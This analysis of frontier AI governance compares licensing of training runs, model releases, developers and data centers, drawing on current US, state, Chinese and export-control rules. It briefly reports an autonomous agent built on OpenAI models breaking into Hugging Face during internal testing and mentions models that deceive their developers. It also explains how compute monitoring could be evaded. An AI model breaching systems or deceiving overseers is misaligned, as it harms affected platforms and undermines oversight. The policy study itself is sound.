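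California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it can't block a model's release on the grounds that the framework is weak.

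New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Developers had to begin registering with the state in November 2026. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that no existing law sets a standard of adequate safety, and that without one a regulator would have no basis for refusing a license.

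China's rules are the closest thing to a model license in force. Under its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The procedure is officially a filing, but companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public only at the end of that August, after the regulator cleared it. Officials can hold up a filing if they find the assessment inadequate, which makes the procedure a license by the definition used here.

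This license has a different purpose, however. The technical standard China issued for these assessments in 2024 mainly covers a model's outputs. For example, a provider must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and show that the model refuses at least 95% of those used in testing. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under the measures. Nor do the measures license the data center where the laboratory trained the model.

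### The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress

The most prominent American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add audits and an emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these duties would vary with the developer's size.

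The bill does include a license, but it would go to auditors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organizations to assess developers' practices. The government would decide which organizations are qualified and ordinarily leave the assessments to them.

The bill's emergency power is stronger. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government could therefore stop a training run, which the European Commission's power to recall models from the market is not designed to do. But a developer could proceed until the secretary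 made that finding. The secretary could not act merely because it was unclear whether a model was safe, whereas a licensing authority could refuse an application for that reason.

Two other bills would divide the powers differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released the Secure AI Act in July as part of a package. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyzes the act in detail.

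| Bill | Coverage | What the government could do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models above 10^26 training operations | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Civil or criminal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
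| Secure AI Act | Models that perform well on tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public safety | Test a model during the 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |

Warner's bill would require developers to provide the access they can now offer voluntarily. A developer would have to give the NSA a model's parameters and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. It would also have to enter the model in a public registry. The NSA could then advise the developer on security threats, but the developer could ignore the advice and would not have to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, the bill would let the government learn about a model but not block it.

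A recent incident exposed a gap in the Kill Switch Act. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might not have covered it, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and only to incidents outside structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers internal use, so it would fit such a case better, provided that the secretary judged the risk both imminent and catastrophic.

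The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, which made some kind of frontier law more likely but made the future of the FRONTIER Act less certain. Trahan has been reworking the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without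 him.

She had not published the full text by late November. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on January 3.

Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate next year, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In early December they still had not reached consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether federal law should displace state law, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

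### Power, water and siting rules

Data centers already need many kinds of permits, but these mostly concern the building's effects on its surroundings. A county may refuse planning permission because of noise, and a utility may refuse a connection because the grid is full, but neither has reason to ask what the chips will be used for.

Political pressure on data centers in 2026 has mostly been of this kind too. In November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. In Congress, the No Harm Data Centers Act would make operators pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader permitting bill that would direct federal regulators to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centers with electricity. A local ban can stop a frontier data center as effectively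 as the loss of a license could, but it also stops ordinary data centers.

Warner's package includes a bill of this type, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act. Any data center that demands at least 25 megawatts of power would have to report its water and electricity use, its backup generators and its distance from neighboring property. New sites would file estimates at least 180 days before opening. The federal government would publish the information every year, and contracts that required secrecy about it would be void. Operators could be fined up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to. The disclosure rules would apply whether or not a site does AI work. Only the bill's tax section singles out AI, by denying a tax break to AI data centers that lack a green-building certificate. A building counts as an AI data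 center if at least 20% of it is used for AI, but King & Spalding points out that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%.

Warner's threshold is meant for power and water, but it comes close to identifying the sites that could train a frontier model. At 700 watts each, about 35,700 H100s would use all 25 megawatts, leaving none for cooling. They would provide about 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s. In 90 days at 40% utilization, such a site could perform about 1.1×10^26 operations, barely above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A register of sites above 25 megawatts would therefore include nearly every site that could complete a covered run on H100s in that time. It would miss more sites capable of such a run as newer chips do more work per watt. It would also include many data centers that store email and stream films, so an official would need other information to find the AI sites.

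British rules follow a similar division. The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which entitles them to more official help in an emergency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would place security duties on data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents to the regulator, Ofcom. These duties are meant to keep services running and secure. They overlap with the cybersecurity conditions that Brad Smith wanted in a facility license, but they would not restrict which training runs an operator could host.

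### Precedents for controlling AI facilities

Executive Order 14110 came closer to regulating facilities for the sake of AI by requiring reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The threshold applied to machines in a single data center joined by a very fast network, the arrangement a large training run needs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Executive Order 14409 did not restore the requirement. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs security agencies to help companies protect their data centers, for instance through joint testing and technical support, but it does not require anyone to get a license.

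The closest precedent for a facility license applies only abroad. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, so it can set conditions that foreign data centers must meet to buy them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a "data center verified end user" status that let trusted operators import chips without a separate license for each shipment. President Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 expanded this into a worldwide system. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded that month, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, explained how the system would work.

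The rule gave most countries outside a group of close allies three ways to import chips. An order below the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s needed little more than a notification. A larger order needed a license and counted toward a national cap of roughly 50,000. An operator that wanted still more chips could apply to become a verified end user. It would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, partly to protect the parameters of any model stored at the site. It would also have to account for all its chips twice a year, and American officials could inspect the site in person. Heim also described a way to check a chip's location remotely by timing how long it takes to respond to signals from computers in known places.

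These conditions closely resemble those in ControlAI's proposed compute license, which also requires operators to track their hardware. Enforcement differs because the United States had no authority over a building in Abu Dhabi and relied on its ability to withhold the next shipment of chips. Within the United States, a statute could instead forbid unlicensed sites to operate.

The diffusion rule also required licenses to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. A year later, Commerce had to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by private letter, whereas the rule would have restricted them under published terms.

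Commerce has continued to authorize individual projects. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Separately, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then.

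Even when each sale requires a license, a company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, as Chinese developers did through data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that loophole, and lawmakers are trying to use the annual defense bill to ban remote access. If they succeed, American law will regulate who may use advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia more closely than it regulates what anyone trains on the same chips in the United States.

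## Should a developer's license attach to the company or to the model?

The restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 applied to two named models, but the agreement that ended them applied to the company. A legislature that wanted to license AI developers would also have to choose between licensing each model and licensing the company, and how developer licenses compare with facility licenses depends on that choice. A regulator that licenses models needs to know about each large training run, which data center operators can help it detect. If it licenses companies, it also has to judge matters those operators don't see, such as how a laboratory screens new employees.

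### Licensing each model

Soon after Altman's testimony, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a case for licensing at two stages in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. They reserved licensing for the riskiest work and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

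They began with a license for wide release, which would work much as drug approval does. To get and keep the license, a developer would have to show that the model met a set of safety standards. But they doubted that this would be enough if models became capable of large-scale harm, so they also suggested a license for development. They pointed out that a model could be stolen before release, and that employees and paid testers often use a model for some time before the public can. Some developers may never release a model at all, and instead sell intellectual property they produce with it.

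To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Most of these duties concern how the company works rather than any particular model. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues observe that at either stage a government could license "either the activity or the entity". They argue for when a license should apply but leave open what it should attach to.

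*Certified Safe* (2024) attaches the license to the model and sets out a detailed procedure. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft, and describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would go through five stages and need the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

The first stage takes place while the developer is still deciding what to build. The developer reports how much computing it plans to use, including fine-tuning, and the model enters the process if the total is above 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could also include a model slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design.

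The developer then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the data center. The regulator would also have to approve the data center. The developer must also forecast how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts checks these forecasts closely, because they determine how strict the precautions need to be.

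During training, the developer saves intermediate copies of the model and tests them. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it has to revise its later forecasts. If a model had already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training, and the developer expected it to improve much further, the board could order a pause. Meanwhile, the developer and the board agree on a list of requirements for release and on experiments to show that the model meets each of them.

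Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of them. If the model falls short, the developer can either alter it, which means repeating many of the earlier tests, or ask for approval of a narrower use. The final approval lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. The last stage continues as long as the model is in service, with inspections, incident reports and periodic tests for new abilities.

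A developer would need approval for each new generation of models, which gives the regulator some leverage. *Certified Safe* argues that a company whose best model is out of date within a year needs to keep the regulator's trust, since its next approval might otherwise take longer. The weakest part of the plan is the list of requirements. Aviation rules can be as specific as requiring ten minutes of emergency lighting, because regulators have decades of experience with aircraft. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* says that writing one needs significant further work.

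### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie essay mentioned earlier, argues that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers because of what they are and do as companies. It discusses duties ranging from publishing safety information to the site licenses and constant inspection used for nuclear power, but it does not argue for a license or any other particular duty. Its reasoning about whom a law should cover still applies to a developer license.

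Their main complaint about model thresholds is that training compute no longer tracks capability closely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a question before answering it, and does better on many tasks with more compute for this step. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this run-time compute. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly, as earlier sections described.

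Counting the compute is also difficult. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a statute would have to specify whether the repeated work counts. If models begin to learn continuously while customers use them, training will have no clear end. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but expect the answers to vary by state.

Microsoft's blueprint would have avoided some of this by moving to a threshold based on what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Dangerous abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when they are most likely to emerge.

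A regulator that examined only models could miss risks that don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build powerful models of its own. A laboratory's executives might quietly abolish the committee meant to oversee them, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a threshold based on spending. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change more slowly than its models, so legislators would seldom need to revise the threshold.

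A developer might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. The paper replies that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already let officials treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few candidates an attempt would be obvious. Accounting within a single company could be a bigger problem. A large technology company employs engineers who work on both general-purpose models and ordinary products, and it would have some freedom to decide which salaries to count.

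A law can also use a model to identify the company and then regulate the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, and suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 comes close to this, but it bases its heaviest duties on revenue rather than spending. A new laboratory with wealthy investors and few customers could spend billions of dollars and still avoid those duties.

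| | Training license | Release license | Developer license |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company applies | Before each covered training run | Before it offers each covered model | When it reaches the threshold, and at any renewal |
| What the regulator mainly examines | Plans, security and forecasts | Tests of the finished model | Procedures, security and all the company's models |
| What needs no further approval | Runs below the threshold | Training, and internal use unless the law includes it | New models and updates that meet the license's conditions |

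### Weekly updates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that developers changed their models' parameters "on a near-weekly basis" in 2025, to add features or fix faults. Ball takes this as a reason to regulate companies rather than models, although his own plan is voluntary. Developers certified by private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

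Suppose a developer gets a license to release a model in January and then updates it every week. If the law treated every update as a new model, the developer would have to apply 52 times a year, under a procedure that *Certified Safe* designed for companies that release a new generation every one or two years. The law could instead count only large updates, but it would then have to define "large". Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating a light risk assessment about every three months and before any large update, and admit that the term needs a more precise definition. A developer could spread a major improvement over 13 weekly updates, none of them large, and the regulator might learn of it only at the next quarterly assessment.

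*Certified Safe* proposes a workable process for repairs. A developer that wanted to retrain a model to address a newly discovered danger would notify the regulator and might have to repeat some tests while customers continued to use the model. The paper is less detailed about other updates, and suggests only that small changes to an existing model might not need a full review board.

If the license attached to the company, the law would not have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could update its models without applying again. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to make a system much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm.

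Someone would still have to determine which decisions are major, which is probably about as hard as determining which updates are large. But a mistake would matter less under a developer license, because a company that misjudged an update would have failed to file a report, not distributed an unlicensed product as it would under a model license. The disadvantage is that the company would have to report the update but wouldn't need the regulator's approval. If the law made approval of major decisions a condition of the developer license, it would in effect bring back the model license for those decisions.

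### Systems built from several models

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that can carry out long tasks on its own but lacks dangerous, unpublished knowledge of biology. The other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. An examiner who tested only the stronger model would find nothing wrong, and the weaker one might fall below the compute threshold and never be examined. A developer could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which would need a license.

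*Certified Safe* deals with part of this problem. It would regulate the model but not the products that companies build on it, though its experiments would have to account for the extra software that can make a model more capable. That would help with one model and its tools, but it would not ensure that anyone tested two separately trained models together.

A regulator with authority over the whole company could look at both models and at how employees combine them. But if the models come from different companies and a customer combines them, neither developer's license would cover the combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier developers, or companies acting for them, to build and control most of the widely used systems. If they are wrong, a developer license would leave much the same gap as a model license.

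### Models that stay inside the company

A training license covers a model that only employees use, while a release license does not. *Certified Safe* would also require approval for internal use, perhaps with fewer tests for bias if only trusted employees had access. But a developer could secretly copy the model when a supervised training run ended and give the copy to its engineers. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems in its plan, which relies partly on whistleblowers to expose such copying. It says officials would be more likely to detect the training run itself.

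A developer license could set rules for internal use of every model, including those below any compute threshold. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger depends on the model and on the company's trading strategies, staff and other software. An inspector could ask about all of these without first showing that the company had deployed an unapproved model. A company determined to hide something could still mislead the inspector.

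A release license would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, because it began during OpenAI's internal testing. A developer license could have required OpenAI to isolate such tests properly, whichever model it used. A training license could have included a similar condition, because the authorization in *Certified Safe* covers safety measures during early testing as well as training. For internal use, a developer license has a large advantage over a release license and a smaller one over a training license.

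### The small company with a dangerous model

A company can build a dangerous model without spending $1 billion a year. *Certified Safe* estimates that training a model with the capabilities its threshold implies cost just over $150 million in 2024. A company could have trained such a model and spent another $800 million on research that year without reaching Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold. The cost is also likely to fall. *Certified Safe* cites a projection by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security that the same capabilities will cost only $1 million by 2028.

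A model license would cover this company if its training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, however little it spent on anything else. It would not cover a company that reached the same capabilities with less compute. It could cover a company that adapted someone else's open-weight model, if the law defined developers as broadly as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. A law based only on spending would miss that company too, because adapting a model can cost very little.

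Ball and Ramakrishnan find this objection more worrying than the one about subsidiaries. They reply that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own, such as models that deceive their developers during training, so rules for those companies would still be necessary, even if no longer sufficient. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build dangerous models, lawmakers might write a second set of company rules for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models might then be conceivable, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They concede that they have no "very good answer" for regulating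 AI behind the frontier.

Their reply is a good argument for regulating large developers as companies, but a weak one for using spending alone to decide which companies to regulate. A law could instead require a developer license of any company that either spends more than $1 billion a year or trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would cover the small company with a large training run. It would bring back the difficulties of counting compute, but mainly for companies below the spending threshold, since the others would need a license anyway. A small company that built a dangerous model with less compute than that would still be exempt, as it would be under a model license with the same compute threshold.

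## Which license is easier to enforce?

To enforce a license, a regulator has to find everyone who needs one, learn what they are doing, prove it when they break a condition, and impose a penalty. Large data centers are easy to find, and their operators' records make good evidence. But an operator usually knows little about how dangerous a customer's model is, or how carefully the customer tests it. A regulator has to get that information from the developer.

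### Finding who needs a license

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people also needed to build a model. One is that large clusters are easy to detect. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. A large AI data center can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a power supply that few other buildings require.

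Whoever holds a chip can also cut off a user's access to it, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Computing power is easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. Very few companies design and make the chips. TSMC manufactures a large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML builds, and Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of data center GPU design at over 90%. A government could therefore learn a lot about where chips went by asking a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry that would track AI chips.

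A finished model is much harder to find. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability because people can copy the file and may need only a few dozen chips to run it. They also admit that buildings can escape notice. Some data centers are underground or inside other industrial sites, although as of 2024 nobody had shown that an AI supercomputer could be hidden this way. An official who finds a data center still doesn't know which models are on it.

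The number of facilities that would need a license depends mostly on the threshold. The table compares ControlAI's threshold with the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. It assumes eight-chip H100 servers that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, the figure Sastry and colleagues use.

| | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to reach the threshold | About 101 | About 101,000 |
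| Power for the servers, without cooling | About 130 kilowatts | About 129 megawatts |
| Most sites that one million H100s could bring to the threshold | About 9,900 | 9 |

The last row gives a maximum, because companies concentrate their chips in large sites and would not really spread a million H100s across 9,900 buildings. The lower threshold could still cover a great many small sites, while the higher one would cover few enough for officials to visit them all. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An H100 site at 10^20 FLOP/s would have been in that group, but most of the group probably fell short of that threshold, because many large data centers run mainly ordinary software. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s had only a fifth of the computing capacity needed to reach it. The number of large AI sites has probably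 grown a lot since then.

Electricity records would be a good way to find sites near the higher threshold but a poor way to find those near the lower one. According to Heim and colleagues, the European Union requires data centers to report their energy performance if they have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s. A site that had only just reached ControlAI's threshold would therefore not have to report. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress that would require annual environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts, enough to power about 39,000 H100s, or roughly 4×10^19 FLOP/s. Unlike Senator Warner's disclosure bill, this bill covers only AI sites, so it would give a licensing authority a nearly complete list of those above 10^20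 FLOP/s without any extra work. For sites of 100 chips, the authority would have to rely on sales records or on owners coming forward.

If regulators licensed operators instead of buildings, the list would be even shorter. Heim and colleagues name nine companies as the most notable operators of very large data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Smaller providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda would also need a license if the threshold were low.

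Frontier developers are just as few, and most are famous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that governments could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. Sastry and colleagues used a looser definition and counted tens of organizations. Officials don't need satellite images to find a well-known developer such as OpenAI. The advantage of regulating facilities is that it can lead officials to developers they have never heard of, because those developers also need chips.

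Models are harder to count than companies. Belfield wrote that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Ten companies with two runs each would submit 20 applications for training licenses a year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require more applications, since Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2×10^25. An exact count is difficult because developers often don't publish how much computing they used and may not announce models they keep private.

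### Learning what a licensee is doing

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between the government and AI developers. Airlines already do this when they check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. A compute provider could protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, check that the use matched what the customer had declared, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

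Providers already collect much of the information they would need, mainly to bill accurately and keep their equipment working. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies, published research and interviews with six providers.

| Information | What it can reveal | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who is renting the chips | Much of it |
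| Type of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job is training or something else | To some extent, probably by making the job slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The type of job and how much computing it took | To some extent, probably by making the job slower |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is building | Operators do not normally see this |

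An operator can sometimes rule out a run of 10^26 operations at its site from chip type and hours alone. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most about 7.7×10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, so the operator knows from the invoice that the customer did not complete such a run there. With 20,000 chips over the same period, the maximum is about 1.5×10^26, and the customer could have passed the threshold by using more than about 65% of the theoretical capacity. The operator would need measurements from the machines to determine whether the customer did.

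It would also need to know what the customer did with the capacity. The same chips could have trained one large model, trained several small ones, or only run a model that answered questions from the public. Very large training runs are recognizable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the outside world. In one set of experiments on more than 3,000 jobs, software using only such measurements sorted AI jobs by the type of model with 95% accuracy.

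Heim and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If an operator checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were covered training runs, and its software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 9 or 10 of the covered runs along with about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare their work, and that operators use the software to check the declarations and follow up on doubtful cases. A customer that disguised its work would be harder to catch.

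An operator can't normally tell what data or model a customer is using, let alone whether the model could help someone design a weapon. Cloud companies build their systems so that their staff can't read customers' work. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which runs a job inside a protected part of the chip, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. The technology was not ready for this when they wrote in 2024.

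The developer has almost all the information that the operator lacks. It knows how it trained the model and what tests it ran, and it can ask the employees who noticed something odd. California already requires large developers to share a little of this. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A developer license could require much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has listed what outside investigators would need to understand why a model misbehaved. Among other things, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts,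 interview staff and search the training data. A data center operator could not normally provide any of this.

But the developer also has a reason to hide bad news. Heim and colleagues say that self-reporting by AI companies may not always be reliable, and that the incentives to obscure results are growing. The regulator would need experts to test and audit what developers reported. Smith, in his article on licensing, noted that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. An agency without that expertise might collect hundreds of pages from a developer and overlook the most important information. Checking how many chips a customer had rented would take far less expertise.

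The operator's evidence is most valuable when the operator is a separate company. If a laboratory owns its data center, the same managers control both the training run and its records. Those records would not be independent evidence even if the laboratory had the same duties as other providers, so officials would have to inspect the site or read its meters themselves.

### Proving a breach

Proving that a company is running an unlicensed data center is fairly simple. An inspector has to show that the site holds enough chips to exceed the threshold, but not that anyone used them dangerously. The parties would mainly argue over how to calculate capacity, and a well-drafted law could settle that by specifying which number format to use in the calculation.

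Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centers receive regular, anonymized reports on how the chips are used. One method would be to send cryptographic problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was working on. Inspectors could later visit to check that the reports matched the equipment and that nobody had tampered with it.

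A regulator can use the same records to prove that a developer trained a model without a license. If a company released a model far better than its declared training runs could have produced, the regulator could ask every large provider how much computing the company rented over the past year, much as a tax authority requests bank records when someone's spending doesn't match their income. Providers' billing records are difficult or impossible for the company to alter, and they still exist after it deletes its own files. The regulator would not need to license facilities to get these records, because a law could require providers to keep them without making them get a license to operate.

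Breaches of safety conditions are harder to prove, and most conditions on a developer license would be safety conditions. Some could be precise. If a license bars models from reaching the internet during a hacking test, officials can check the network logs to see whether one did. Others, such as a duty to manage catastrophic risks adequately, would be open to argument. In 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as being in its infancy, with leading developers still discovering new abilities and safety problems in their models after release. An official who claimed that a company's tests were inadequate would have to argue with the company's experts, who know the model much better.

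California has had this difficulty even with SB 53, which imposes duties but requires no license. In August 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A licensing authority would have a stronger position when a company first applied, because the company would have to convince it. After granting the license, the authority would probably have to prove a breach to revoke it.

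### Imposing a sanction

Closing a data center is the harshest penalty under a facility license, and a regulator would often hesitate to use it. Most data centers also host work unrelated to AI, and Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Amazon and NVIDIA that 80% to 90% of AI computing went to running finished models rather than training new ones. If officials closed a shared site because one tenant had trained a model without permission, they would also cut off every company whose website or payment system ran there. An operator that knows this may doubt that officials will ever close its site, and the threat would then have little effect on its behavior.

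The threat of closure is more credible at a site with a single tenant, because closing it would mainly hurt the company that broke the rules. That company's customers would suffer too, though, and it might move its work to another licensed site.

Regulators could avoid this problem by ordering an operator to cut off one customer. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible, because operators already control who can use their machines and routinely suspend accounts. An operator could also reduce a customer's share of the chips or delay a suspicious job while officials investigated. It could not reliably block one model and leave the customer's others running, because it can't see which model a job contains. Heim and colleagues consider such selective blocking currently impossible unless the operator looks at the customer's code or data. To block a single model without that access, the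 regulator would have to order the developer to do it.

Revoking a developer's license doesn't affect the other tenants of the data centers it uses. But the company would still have its trained models and staff, and it might have years left on its contracts for chips. It could secretly keep using a model internally, on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Its researchers could join a competitor or start a new firm. To make sure the company stopped its work, the regulator would need data center operators to stop supplying it with computing.

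A revocation could also harm many people who had done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic cut off all the company's customers from two models, which suggests that a government will act against a single developer despite the disruption. A longer ban on a company whose models ran in hospitals and banks would be harder to sustain. Revoking the license for one model would do less damage, since customers could switch to the company's other models.

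Fines don't disrupt anyone's service, but small ones may not deter a large company. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is less than 1% of the $150 million that *Certified Safe* estimated as the cost of training a model at its threshold in 2024.

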